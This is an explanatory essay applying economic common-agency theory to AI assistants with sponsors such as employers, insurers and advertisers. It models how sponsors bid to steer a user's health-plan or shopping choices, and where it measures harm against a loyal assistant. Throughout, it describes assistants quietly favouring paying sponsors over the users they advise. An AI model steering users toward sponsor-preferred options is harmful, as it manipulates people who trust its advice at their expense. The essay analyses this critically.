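# When several AI assistants with different sponsors act on one user, who steers?

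## Who are the sponsors, and what does it mean to steer a user?

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in conversation and increasingly carry out tasks. People consult them about purchases, medical care and work. Often someone else, such as an employer, insurer, vendor or advertiser, has chosen the assistant, pays for it and sets its goals. That party is the assistant's sponsor, and the person whose decision the assistant influences is the user. One user may deal with several sponsors at once, whose aims conflict with one another and partly with hers. Economists have studied similar situations since the 1980s, with tax authorities, lobbyists and manufacturers as the sponsors, and much of the theory for the AI case comes from their models.

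An American employee who has a few weeks in autumn to choose her medical cover for the coming year may use AI assistants from three different sponsors. Her employer may provide one: Oracle, which sells personnel software, has a "benefits analyst" agent that acts as a personal adviser on health, dental and vision cover. Her insurer may provide another. In March, UnitedHealthcare (2026) introduced Avery, which answers members' questions about coverage, costs and claims and was open at launch to about 6.5 million members of employer-sponsored plans. If she rings a broker to compare those plans with cover on the open market, she may reach a third. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how the broker eHealth turned to voice AI after struggling with its call volume, especially in the enrolment season for Medicare, the federal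 scheme that mainly covers older people. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports an eHealth survey in which 48% of respondents had used an AI tool to look over health insurance offerings, though eHealth has an obvious interest in the subject.

The three sponsors benefit from her choices in different ways. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) from KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that 71% of covered workers belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills out of its own money. Such an employer saves directly when she uses cheaper care, though it also wants her to stay healthy and keep working there. Oracle advertises its agent as a way both to help employees make better-informed choices and to reduce the organisation's costs. An insurer that pays the claims itself gains when members choose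 cheaper treatment, while one that only administers a self-funded plan for a fee has to please the employer, its client. A broker typically earns commissions from insurers, so it gains when she enrols in a plan, and possibly gains more from some plans than from others. Each sponsor's objective overlaps with hers to some degree, because all three would lose if her cover were so poor that she complained or left.

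The sponsors can pay or penalise her. The average family premium in KFF's survey was $28,303, of which workers paid $7,471, and an employer that sets the worker's share can make one plan cheap for her and another expensive. Of the firms that offer cover, 7% give extra pay or benefits to employees who decline it. Sponsors can also influence her through what an assistant tells her: which plan it mentions first, which costs it estimates and what it leaves out. UnitedHealthcare presents Avery as a guide to "quality, affordable network providers", but when insurer and member split a bill, a provider can be affordable for one and not the other. An assistant can also act for her. Avery can phone a primary care practice in the insurer's network and book the appointment, and she may then never look at practices outside the network.

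### Principals, agents and assistants

Economists describe this kind of influence as a relationship between an agent, who makes a choice, and a principal, who cares what the agent chooses. When shareholders design a manager's bonus, they are the principal and the manager is their agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended the model to cases in which one agent's action affects several principals, who usually disagree about what the agent should do and who each offer incentives without coordinating. The agent they all try to influence is called the common agent. Competing firms that sell to the same consumer are principals with a common agent, as *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) points out, and so are several regulators that oversee one company.

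No principal can work out its best offer without considering the others' offers. If the employer raises its subsidy for one plan, the insurer's reward for choosing a different plan may no longer be large enough to attract the employee. The insurer then has reason to change the reward, which may give the employer reason to reconsider the subsidy. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Here, that means the employer cannot do better by changing only the subsidy, and the insurer cannot do better by changing only the reward. An equilibrium need not be good for the employee, and there may be more than one. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, analyze the sale of a two-part object to two bidders and list six equilibria for the same pair of valuations. In four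 of them, the parts do not go to the bidders who value them most.

AI developers and economists mean different things by "agent." *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act to achieve goals in complex environments with limited human input. This definition describes abilities, whereas the economist's agent is whoever has the choice to make in a game, whether or not she works for the principals or has ever heard of them. When her employer and her insurer both offer the employee money, she is the agent in the economic sense, while the software on her screen is the agent in the developers' sense.

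The two vocabularies overlap in places. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the designer of an AI system to a principal and the system to an agent working under an incomplete contract. The designer cannot write down everything she wants, so she cannot be sure what the system is optimising. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed standard for coordinating AI systems that belong to different owners, defines a principal as the party a system acts for and is accountable to. On that definition, the benefits assistant's principal is the employer, and the employee is the person it talks to. Most AI development has assumed that the principal and the person the system talks to are the same. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives an example where they are different, a service called Pine AI that telephones companies to dispute a customer's bills. It would be a mistake for Pine AI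 to be as helpful as possible to the person on the line. "Assistant" is the safer word for the software, because "agent" can then keep its meaning in economics.

### Three arrangements

Sponsors can influence the user directly by rewarding or penalising what she does. The employer subsidises one plan and the insurer attaches a wellness bonus to another. The user is then the common agent. Bernheim and Whinston call this kind of common agency intrinsic because the decision is naturally hers rather than delegated to her. Any assistants involved do little more than deliver the offers.

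Alternatively, several sponsors may share one assistant, which recommends or buys on the user's behalf while they pay for its favour. Here the common agent is the assistant, or more precisely the company that runs it, and the sponsors influence the user through it. Bernheim and Whinston call common agency delegated when several parties voluntarily give one intermediary the right to make certain decisions, and they find it in wholesale trade and among insurance, travel and property agents. They add that the principals' interests conflict even when their products hardly compete, because the intermediary has limited selling effort to divide among them. Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between parties as a matchmaker does. A shared assistant is a go-between, even if it talks like a representative.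 How well the user fares depends on how much weight the company gives to her benefit against the sponsors' money, and it may consider her benefit only because it fears that disappointed users will leave.

With rival assistants, each sponsor runs its own, and the user consults several before deciding for herself. Suppose that sponsors can't change what the plans cost her or choose for her, and can only affect what she believes. They are then playing a game of persuasion, which differs from common agency because nobody offers her anything in return for her choice. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the theory of influence through information alone. Unlike a payment, information doesn't change which plan is best for her, only which one she thinks is best, and if she reasons well she will allow for the motives of whoever supplied it.

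In such a game, each sponsor chooses a disclosure rule, a fixed policy for what its assistant tells the user in each situation. An insurer's rule might be to recommend its narrow-network plan to everyone with low expected bills and to mention the network only when asked. The theory normally assumes commitment: the sponsor fixes the rule before it learns the details of the user's case, and she knows the rule when she interprets the advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. In its model, the providers simultaneously commit to rules for continuing any conversation. The user, who knows every rule, talks to the assistants, revises her beliefs and takes the action that looks best. The equilibrium is among the providers. The paper's example of commitment is releasing an AI model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

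That example is only partly convincing. Fixed weights do determine how a model behaves, but an employee has no practical way to learn the rule that determines what her employer's assistant says, and the company can replace the model next month. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that commitment may be a problematic assumption in many settings, but defend it as a useful benchmark.

Actual products combine these arrangements. Avery, for example, informs members, points them to rewards and makes bookings in one conversation. The models are still worth keeping separate, because a remedy for slanted information may have no effect on a subsidy.

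### Steering and harm

Here, a sponsor steers a user to the extent that changing the sponsor's objective, with all else fixed, changes what the user does. This counterfactual definition does not depend on anyone's tone or stated intentions. Suppose the insurer came to earn more on a different plan. The insurer is steering the employee if she would then choose differently, but not if she would choose the same plan anyway, however insistent its assistant is.

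When there are several sponsors, "all else" should cover the user's own preferences, the facts about the plans and the other sponsors' objectives. It should not cover the other sponsors' strategies, because those sponsors will respond. An insurer's assistant may be very persuasive when a researcher tests it alone, yet hardly steer the user in a market where the broker's assistant would promptly correct it. If there are several equilibria, the user's choice might also change because the players have moved from one equilibrium to another, and the insurer's objective would then explain little of the change.

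Harm is a separate quantity, measured against the aligned benchmark, which is the benefit the user would get from one assistant that shared her objective exactly. If U* is that benefit and U is the benefit she actually gets, the harm is U* − U. Collina and colleagues define their version of the benchmark using a provider that picks its conversation rule to make the user as well off as possible, given that she responds to it sensibly. Even this provider can't foresee everything, so if she chooses a plan with a high deductible (the amount she pays before cover begins) and then breaks a leg in an accident nobody could have foreseen, her bad luck does not count as harm.

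A hypothetical example shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose plan A is worth $3,000 a year to the employee after premiums and expected bills, plan B $2,600 and plan C $1,500. Without advice, she would stay in C because she was in it last year. The insurer's assistant talks her into B because the insurer earns most on it, and would have talked her into A if the insurer had earned most on that. The insurer is steering her, even though she is $1,100 better off than she would have been without advice. A loyal assistant would have led her to A, so the harm measured against that baseline is $400.

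If the insurer had earned the most on A from the start, its assistant would have led her to A and the harm would have been zero. The steering would have been just as strong, because a different objective would still have produced a different choice. Harm can also occur without steering. If the assistant has the wrong premium tables and sends everybody to C regardless of the insurer's objective, she loses $1,500 against the benchmark.

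This is why a sponsor's influence over a user is not in itself evidence against the sponsor. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults a medical model backed by a drug company. Other things being equal, the model favours better treatments, but it also favours the company's own drugs. Her patients could do much better than if she had no model, but still worse than if she had a loyal one. Critics of sponsored assistants tend to compare them with a loyal assistant, and defenders with no assistant at all, so the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the user is worse off.

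### Sponsored assistants already in use

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues for a legal duty of loyalty and adopts a classification of assistants by setting. Personal assistants work inside consumer apps such as calendars, travel planners and finance tools. Workplace assistants handle jobs like procurement and contract drafting. Infrastructure assistants operate in systems such as transport networks and public benefits administration, where one faulty eligibility decision can spread through several linked programmes. The likely sponsor is a consumer platform in the first setting, an employer in the second and a public body in the third. The user's freedom to go elsewhere also varies, since a shopper can close an app more easily than an employee can refuse her company's software or a claimant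 can choose another benefits office.

Amazon, the brief's main example, introduced Buy for Me in April 2025, which purchases goods from other retailers' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 it added that ability to a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), shoppers had to click an icon to open the previous assistant, Rufus, whereas the new one appears by default in the search bar. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. Advertisers can place sponsored products inside the conversation, their existing campaigns qualify automatically, and Alexa can complete the purchase. This is a shared assistant, as is ChatGPT now that it carries advertising, but Amazon also sells its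 own goods and so has a stake in the recommendation beyond the advertisers' fees.

Genasci Smith and colleagues object that shoppers do not learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect what it recommends. They infer from Amazon's incentives that the assistant could steer shoppers towards advertising partners, but they do not measure whether it does. Amazon Ads offers something closer to a measurement. It tells advertisers that adding a prompt, an AI-powered opening to a conversation about the product, to one type of sponsored ad raises conversions by 6%. Amazon does not explain how it arrived at the figure and has every reason to quote a flattering one. If the figure is right, though, advertisers who pay for a place in the conversation do change what some shoppers buy, which is steering or very close to it. The figure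 does not show whether those shoppers are worse off, since a loyal assistant might have picked the same products for them.

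## What happens when sponsors can reward or penalise the user directly?

When sponsors attach money to the user's options, even a perfectly loyal assistant would add that money to each option's value to her and recommend the option with the highest total. How well she does then depends on how the sponsors bid against each other and whether she can turn down an offer.

### Bidding for her choice

In *Menu Auctions*, Bernheim and Whinston model this contest as a game. The sponsors first announce, simultaneously and independently, how much they will pay the user for each action she might take. She then picks the action that gives her the most, counting her own benefit and all the sponsors' offers. Finally, each sponsor pays what it promised for that action. The model assumes that the sponsors know one another's gains, which Bernheim and Whinston call restrictive but often a good approximation.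 Construction firms bidding for a government contract, for example, usually have a fair idea of their rivals' costs.

Let g_i(a) be what action a is worth to sponsor i before any payment, t_i(a) the amount it offers for that action, and n_i the profit it keeps in the end. The sponsor's offer is truthful if

t_i(a) = max(0, g_i(a) − n_i).

The sponsor settles on a profit and offers the user any value a plan brings it above that amount. If one plan is worth 3 more to the sponsor than another, the sponsor offers 3 more for it, unless its offer for the worse plan is already zero. "Truthful" refers only to these differences, so a truthful sponsor may still keep a large profit. A truthful equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every sponsor bids this way.

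In this example, the user chooses among three new plans, A, B and C, and all amounts are in hundreds of dollars a year. The employer gains only if she picks B, and a vendor whose service comes with plan C gains only if she picks C.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Employer's gain | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Vendor's gain | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Joint surplus | 10 | 11 | 13 |
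| Employer's offer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Vendor's offer | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| User's total | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The employer can afford to pay up to 5 for B, which would bring the user's total from B to 11. To match that with C, the vendor must pay 7, which leaves it with 2. The user is then indifferent between B and C. In the model, the tie goes to C, which has the larger joint surplus. (In practice, the vendor could add a cent.) She ends with 11, compared with 10 without sponsors. If the vendor had been the only sponsor, it would have had to match only plan A, so it would have paid 6 and left her with 10. The employer's losing bid is therefore worth 1 to her.

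Before payments, C is her worst plan, and she chooses it only because of the vendor. If the vendor's gain had been below 7, she would have chosen B. The vendor is therefore steering her, but she is better off than a loyal assistant could have made her if there were no sponsors. The employer affects how much she is paid but not which plan she chooses.

Her payoff rises with the conflict between the sponsors. If the employer's gain from B were 6 instead of 5, the vendor would have to pay 8 and she would end with 12. The employer would still get nothing. As Bernheim and Whinston point out, a sponsor that comes to value its favourite action more does not generally gain, but its opponents lose. Having two sponsors does not help her if they want the same thing. If the employer's gain of 5 came from C, as the vendor's gain does, the sponsors would jointly gain 14 from a plan that she will accept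 for a payment of 6. They would pay her 6, share the other 8 and leave her with 10.

Sponsors also differ in how much she values each unit they spend on her, so one sponsor can win even when another has more at stake. Bernheim and Whinston extend the model to payments that are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. For example, an employer might let her work from home on Fridays, which costs it little but matters a lot to her. If every unit the employer spends is worth two to her, its gain of 5 counts as 10, and B beats C by 16 to 13.

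### Why truthful bidding maximises the joint surplus, and when bidding fails to

When all offers are truthful, the user picks an efficient action, meaning one that maximises the joint surplus of her and the sponsors. Suppose instead that another action would give a larger joint surplus. Each sponsor's offer for that action exceeds its offer for the chosen one by at least the difference in its own gain. Switching would therefore raise the user's total payoff by at least the increase in joint surplus, so she would have picked the better action to begin with.

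Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons why sponsors should bid truthfully. First, whatever the others offer, a sponsor always has a truthful offer among its best replies, so it loses nothing by using one. Second, truthful equilibria are what they call coalition-proof. This means that no group of sponsors can make all its members better off by changing their offers together, counting only agreements that no smaller group within it would then want to break. Truthful equilibria pass this test because, if the offers of the sponsors outside the group are held fixed and treated as part of what the user likes, the group's truthful offers already maximise the surplus that it shares with her. Conversely, every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the sponsors the same profits as some truthful one.

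Other equilibria can waste surplus because nobody makes a serious offer for the best action. Suppose the user values plan A at 10 and plan D at 4, and her employer and her insurer each gain 4 from D. The joint surplus is 12 with D and 10 with A. If neither sponsor offers anything for D, she stays in A. This is a Nash equilibrium, because either sponsor would have to pay 6 by itself to move her to D, for a gain of only 4. A short conversation between the sponsors would end it, because each could offer 3 and keep a net gain of 1. Similarly, in one of the wasteful equilibria in the two-part auction of *Menu Auctions*, each bidder bids only for the whole object because the other does.

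The outcome also depends on whether she may accept money from both sponsors. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (2026) distinguishes non-exclusive agency, where the agent can accept several contracts, from exclusive agency, where she can accept at most one. Under exclusivity, the two sponsors could not combine their payments, so D would be unattainable even if both bid seriously.

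The user has no reason to prefer an efficient equilibrium. In the D example she gets 10 either way. In the two-part auction, the seller is in her position, and the truthful equilibrium pays the seller 3, the least of the six listed. The wasteful ones pay between 5 and 7. Similarly, with the three plans, the employer could bluff by offering 7 for B, more than B is worth to it, expecting the vendor to outbid it. The vendor would then have to pay 9, and the user would end with 13. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a truthful one, since the employer would lose 2 if she accepted its offer. The 11 she gets in the truthful equilibrium is the least she gets in any Nash equilibrium of the three-plan game.

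Truthful equilibria are more convincing as elegant theory than as predictions. In *Selecting Equilibria in Common Agency Games*, Martimort and Stole (2008) cite experiments by Kirchsteiger and Prat in which simpler "forcing" contracts, which pay for only one action, proved attractive, and they show that such contracts can sustain inefficient outcomes. This objection does not affect the three-plan example, because each sponsor gains from only one plan and its truthful offer is therefore a forcing contract. It matters when a sponsor cares about many actions to different degrees, as an insurer does about every treatment a member might choose.

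The order of the offers also affects her share. Employers usually set premiums before other companies decide on their bonuses, so the offers may not be simultaneous. In *Sequential Common Agency*, Prat and Rustichini (1998) prove that every equilibrium is efficient when sponsors announce their offers one after another. The equilibria they consider most natural, which they call thrifty, leave the agent worse off than truthful bidding does in the simultaneous game. With the three plans, an employer that moves first and foresees that the vendor will outbid it may as well offer nothing. The vendor then pays 6, and the user gets 10 instead of 11. Prat and Rustichini conclude that agents who can design the institution are unlikely to choose sequential offers.

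### The right to refuse

So far the sponsors could only add to her options. If the employer can also impose a penalty of 8 unless she picks B, perhaps as a surcharge on her premium, plan A falls from 10 to 2 and plan C from 4 to −4, while B stays at 6. Even if the vendor gave her its whole gain of 9, C would be worth only 5 to her. She takes B and gets 4 less than she would have with no sponsors, and the employer pays nothing. A loyal assistant could not have helped, because B is now her best option.

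Economists distinguish the two situations with the terms delegated and intrinsic common agency, but the meanings of these terms have changed since 1986. Bernheim and Whinston used them to describe where the power to decide came from. Martimort and Stole (2003), in *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, use them to describe what the agent may refuse. Common agency is delegated if she can accept or reject each offer separately, and intrinsic if she must accept all of them or leave altogether. In this newer sense, an employee who can ignore either bonus is in delegated common agency, even though nobody delegated the choice of plan to her.

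A user who can refuse each offer is guaranteed a minimum payoff. *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) states that, with any one sponsor present, she gets at least what she could have got from the other sponsors' offers without it, and so at least what she would get with no sponsors, which is 10 in the three-plan example. A sponsor facing such a user may as well limit itself to offers of zero or more, since she would reject a penalty.

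If the user must either accept every sponsor's terms or leave, she is guaranteed only what leaving is worth to her. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2018), in *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game*, give the example of a polluting utility regulated by both an environmental agency and a public-utility commission. It must choose an output and accept both regulators' terms, or exit the market. Either regulator can attach very large penalties to some outputs, which deter the utility from choosing them and the other regulator from trying to bring them about. Martimort and Stole (2003) study a manufacturer that must supply both of two retailers or neither. When the retailers know its costs, the manufacturer gets only the value of walking away in every equilibrium the paper characterises.

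Penalties can leave her worse off even when the plan chosen is efficient. A penalty that the employer collects is a transfer, and the employer may prefer the money to the plan it wants her to choose. *Menu Auctions* allows negative offers down to a fixed limit, and truthful equilibria still maximise the joint surplus. Suppose the employer can charge her up to 8 for choosing A or C, but nothing for B. In one truthful equilibrium, it charges 5 for either plan, and the vendor pays her 7 for C. She takes C, as in the original example, and ends up with 4 − 5 + 7 = 6. The threat has moved money from her to the employer, which collects 5 even though she doesn't choose B, and the plan chosen is again the efficient one. In other truthful equilibria, the employer takes more at the vendor's expense, but she still ends up with 6. If the employer could charge for B as well, she could end up with even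 less, down to the value of leaving.

An American employee who buys health cover outside her employer's plan generally gives up most or all of the employer's contribution, which KFF says averages about $20,800 a year for a family premium. She may be able to refuse an insurer's gift card but not her employer's schedule of premiums, so she can be in delegated common agency with one sponsor and something close to intrinsic common agency with another.

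It can also be hard to tell a reward from a penalty. An employer that raises every premium by 8 and then offers a discount of 8 on plan B is making an offer she can refuse. If she refuses, A is worth 2 to her and C is worth −4, the same as under the penalty. Whether the discount is a reward depends on what the premiums would have been if the employer had no interest in her choice. Her right to refuse is therefore worth only as much as the terms she falls back on, and a sponsor that sets those terms can make them worse before the bidding starts.

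### When sponsors cannot see what she does

A sponsor can easily see which plan the user joins, but it is harder to see whether she exercises, takes her medicine or looks for a cheaper clinic. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston study sponsors that observe only outcomes. Here, the outcome could be her medical bills for the year, which depend partly on her effort and partly on luck. The sponsors have to base their payments on those outcomes, which exposes her to risk.

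The sponsors' combined payments lead the user to whatever action she takes at the lowest possible cost. Each sponsor can adjust its own offer to offset the others' payments, so it can set the total as it likes. If a cheaper total would have produced the same action, some sponsor would have switched to it.

The action, however, is efficient only under strict conditions. Bernheim and Whinston find that separate sponsors generally do as well as cooperating ones only when cooperating sponsors would lose nothing by being unable to see the user's action. This happens if she already prefers the action they jointly want, if she has no preference among actions, or if she is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payout. None of these conditions fits health insurance well. People buy it because they dislike risk, and most have preferences about diet and exercise.

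Outside these cases, the usual problem is free-riding. With J sponsors, each in effect weighs only 1/J of their joint gain from more effort against the full cost of inducing it. Suppose a little more exercise would save an employer and an insurer $600 between them but require $400 in extra rewards. They would pay for it if they acted together, but separately each compares $300 with $400, so the extra exercise does not happen. The sponsors bear the loss. In the standard version of the model, the cheapest payments for any level of effort leave the user exactly as well off as if she had declined to take part, so she does not gain from being steered less than the sponsors would like.

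Bernheim and Whinston suggest putting an intermediary between the sponsors and the agent. The sponsors pay the intermediary according to outcomes, and the intermediary alone decides how to reward the agent. This works only if the sponsors cannot deal with the agent directly. Otherwise, each would again adjust the agent's total reward to suit itself.

Two 2026 papers extend the theory of hidden actions with several principals. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) considers principals that know the average result of each level of effort but not how widely results vary around it. For any set of contracts they might use, there is a set of affine contracts that improves every principal's worst case. An affine contract pays a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to the measured results, so its expected payment depends only on the average, which the principals know. This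 helps explain why real bonus schemes are often so simple, but it does not prove that rival principals would settle on the better set. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) shows that enough identical principals that cooperate fully and pool their outcome data can capture almost the entire joint surplus.

### When sponsors do not know what she wants

Sponsors may see what the user does without knowing how much she dislikes doing it. Even truthful-style bidding is then inefficient. A sponsor that raises its offer to persuade reluctant users must also pay more to willing ones, who would have accepted less. It therefore offers less than its full gain from each extra unit of the action. Martimort and Stole (2025) analyse this problem for the case where the user can accept some sponsors' offers and refuse others.

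One of Martimort and Stole's examples can be recast as a health-coaching programme. Two sponsors each gain 2 for every hour the user attends. Attending q hours costs her θq + q²/2, where only she knows θ and the sponsors consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.5, the efficient amount is 3.5 hours. A single sponsor with the combined gain of 4 per hour would induce 3 hours, because it lowers its offer to save money on more willing users. Two separate sponsors induce only 2.5, because each lowers its own offer and ignores the loss this causes the other. Martimort and Stole compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which the common resource is the surplus the user could otherwise keep because of her private knowledge.

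The same logic limits how far many small sponsors can influence the user. As a fixed total gain is divided among more sponsors, each has less reason to pay for influence, and her action approaches what she would do without sponsors. One large sponsor may therefore steer her even when a hundred small ones with the same combined stake would not.

Two opposed sponsors can push a user towards an extreme choice. Martimort and Stole imagine a legislator dividing a budget between two groups with equal stakes. The groups do not know which way the legislator leans, so each concentrates its payments on legislators who already favour it. The leaning then affects the split three times as much as it would if the groups knew it and their payments cancelled out. In Martimort and Stole's example, two thirds of legislators give everything to one side. By the same reasoning, a shopper with a mild preference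 for one brand could end up buying only that brand, because each brand pays mainly the shoppers who already lean its way.

### Why a menu is enough

Each sponsor in these models posts a list of payments. A real sponsor, especially one working through an AI assistant, could also interview the user, ask what other sponsors have offered, promise to beat their terms, or change its own during the conversation. The theory might seem to need a new model for each such scheme.

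The menu theorem, due to Peters (2001) and to Martimort and Stole (2002), makes this unnecessary. As Feng states it, any equilibrium outcome of a game with such general schemes is also an equilibrium outcome of a game in which each sponsor offers a menu and the agent picks from it. Messages matter to her only because of the deals they lead to. If one set of answers gets her a discount on B and another gets her a bonus for C, the sponsor has in effect offered her a choice between the two, and a menu listing both would work equally well.

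For a sponsored assistant, this means that a negotiation of any length is equivalent to a list of the deals it could end in. However, the theorem assumes that the agent, here the user, finds the best deal on the list. A user who does not know that a discount exists, or what to say to get it, cannot in practice choose from the whole list. An assistant of her own would bring her closer to meeting that assumption if it could work through the possible conversations.

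Menus also have to include items that nobody picks. With only one principal, economists can usually assume that it asks the agent for her private information and assigns her a deal in return, a simplification known as the revelation principle. If she has no private information, the principal needs to make only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The simplification fails with several principals. In their 2003 model, Martimort and Stole find that if each of the two retailers can offer the manufacturer only one quantity at one price, and it must supply both or neither, the retailers hold output down to keep prices up, as two rivals in a small market typically do. If they can offer full menus, any output from that level up to the fully competitive one is possible. The manufacturer never chooses the extra items, but they affect the result because they change how it would respond if the other retailer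 altered its terms.

The employer's bid for plan B is an item of this kind. The user does not take it, but it raises her payoff from 10 to 11. A regulator who examined only the payments users received would see that the vendor paid 7, but would miss the employer's bid, which is why the vendor paid 7 rather than 6.

The menu theorem does not identify which menus sponsors will choose. Feng's 2026 paper addresses this gap by taking one sponsor at a time and holding the others' menus fixed. For each deal the sponsor might offer, Feng works out the best total the user could reach by combining it with something from the rival menus. The sponsor then faces an ordinary one-principal problem, because the user's preferences over its deals already account for those menus. The last step is to check that the separate solutions are compatible. When the user is indifferent between several combinations,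 some way of breaking the tie must suit all the sponsors at once, and Feng gives an example where none does.

If the agent is never indifferent between different combinations, the method finds every equilibrium except those that depend on unused menu items. Feng calls these items strategic shields because they deter rivals from changing their offers. In one application, the principals divide the work, with one offering a few broad options and the other letting the agent adjust the details freely within each. In one of Feng's examples, a telecommunications carrier sets service tiers and a device maker tailors handsets to each tier. An employer that offers three plans and an insurer that lets members customise them would be a similar case.

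*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as the agent and competing objectives for its answers as the principals. Each objective is represented by a scoring system. As the model writes, each objective adds an incentive that makes words that serve it more likely. The incentive cannot be negative or exceed the objective's score multiplied by a weight the user sets. The model balances the total incentive against a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour is unique, whereas Bernheim and Whinston's game often has many equilibria. They also show that the pull towards the original behaviour grows with the number of objectives, much as influence fades in Martimort and Stole's model when there are many small sponsors. But these principals have no money at stake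 and the user chooses their weights, whereas a company that pays for influence over an assistant would not normally let the user decide how much its money counts.

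## What happens when several sponsors share one assistant?

When sponsors pay the user, she decides how much their money counts against her own benefit. When they share an assistant, the company that runs it decides. Suppose the company picks the action a with the highest value of

w × u(a) + t_1(a) + t_2(a) + …

Here u(a) is the user's benefit from action a, and t_i(a) is what sponsor i pays the company if she takes it. The welfare weight w is how much the company values a unit of her benefit relative to a unit of the sponsors' money. She follows the assistant's recommendation or lets it act for her. The company is now the common agent, and the sponsors bid for its choice as they previously bid for hers.

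Models of lobbying have the same structure. In 1994, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled a government that sets tariffs to maximise a weighted sum of its citizens' welfare and the campaign contributions of rival industries. The citizens are in the user's position, since they live with tariffs set by a government that takes the industries' money. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, count this model among the many political applications of Bernheim and Whinston's theory.

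Fear of losing users is enough to make w positive. If every dollar the user loses costs the company 50 cents in later business, the company will behave as if w were 0.5. That motive disappears if the user never finds out about the loss.

### What the welfare weight buys her

In the three-plan example, A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the user, the employer gains 5 from B, and the vendor gains 9 from C (all in hundreds of dollars a year). A company with w = 0.5 counts the user's benefit at half, so the plans start at 5, 3 and 2. The employer can offer up to 5 for B, which raises B to 8. The vendor must then pay 6 to raise C to 8. The tie goes to C, as before, so the assistant picks C. The vendor keeps 3, the company receives 6, and the user gets a plan worth 4 with no compensation. A loyal assistant would have led her to A, so the harm is 6, or $600 a year.

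| Welfare weight w | Plan | User's benefit | Vendor pays the company | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | C | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | C | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.4 | C | 4 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |

She gets A only if w exceeds 1.5. The vendor can bid at most 9, so C is worth at most 4w + 9 to the company, while A is worth 10w without any payment. A is worth more when 6w exceeds 9. A company that valued her dollars and the sponsors' dollars equally (w = 1) would still give her C, her worst plan.

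More generally, a sponsor can buy an action that is worse for her whenever its gain exceeds w times her loss. A high weight therefore protects her from large losses better than from small ones. Even at w = 5, a vendor that gained $900 could move her to a plan $170 worse than A, because the company would count her loss as $850.

Below the threshold of w = 1.5, a higher weight increases the vendor's payment without changing the user's choice. The payment rises from 5 at w = 0 to almost 9 just below the threshold, while the user gets 4 throughout. Above the threshold, the company earns nothing from the sponsors. If the company could choose w only to maximize its income from sponsors, it would set w just below 1.5, which is not quite enough to protect the user.

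At w = 1, the sponsors bid as they did when they paid her directly, and the vendor again pays 7 for C. The 7 now goes to the company instead of to her, so she ends with 4 rather than 11. The joint surplus is at its maximum either way, so what she ends with depends on who receives the payment. The company might pass some of the money to her, for example by making the assistant free, but it would have to pass on 6 to leave her as well off as a loyal assistant would.

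Rivalry between the sponsors no longer helps her either. At w = 0.5, the vendor would have paid only 3 if the employer had not bid. The employer's losing bid earns the company an extra 3 without benefiting her.

Plan A gives her 6 more and the vendor 9 less, which lowers the joint surplus from 13 to 10. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore want w below 1.5 and would prefer to compensate her in some other way.

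Lefebvre and Martimort doubt that bidding for influence maximises the total in practice. If it did, competition among lobbies would lead to efficient policy even with no restraints on politicians, a conclusion they call "clearly at odds with reality". In their model, a politician works to get a reform passed, and the lobbies can see whether it passes but not how hard the politician tried. Payments go only from the lobbies to the politician. Lobbies that want the same reform then free-ride on one another, and those with too little at stake pay nothing. When lobbies disagree, the weaker side tends to drop out. Advertisers face a similar problem, because they can observe a sale more easily than how hard an assistant pushed for it. On this account, a shared assistant would serve the few sponsors with the most at stake.

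### Can she buy its loyalty?

Letting the user bid too may not change the plan she gets. Suppose the company gives her interests no weight, so w = 0, but accepts her money on the same terms as everyone else's. Compared with C, plan A is worth 6 more to her and B is worth 2 more, so if she bids truthfully, she offers 6 for A and 2 for B. With the employer's 5, B would bring the company 7. The vendor then pays 7 for C and wins the tie. The user pays nothing and still gets a value of 4 from C, because she can spend at most 6 to avoid it and the vendor can spend 9 to get it. Her bid only raises the vendor's payment from 5 to 7.

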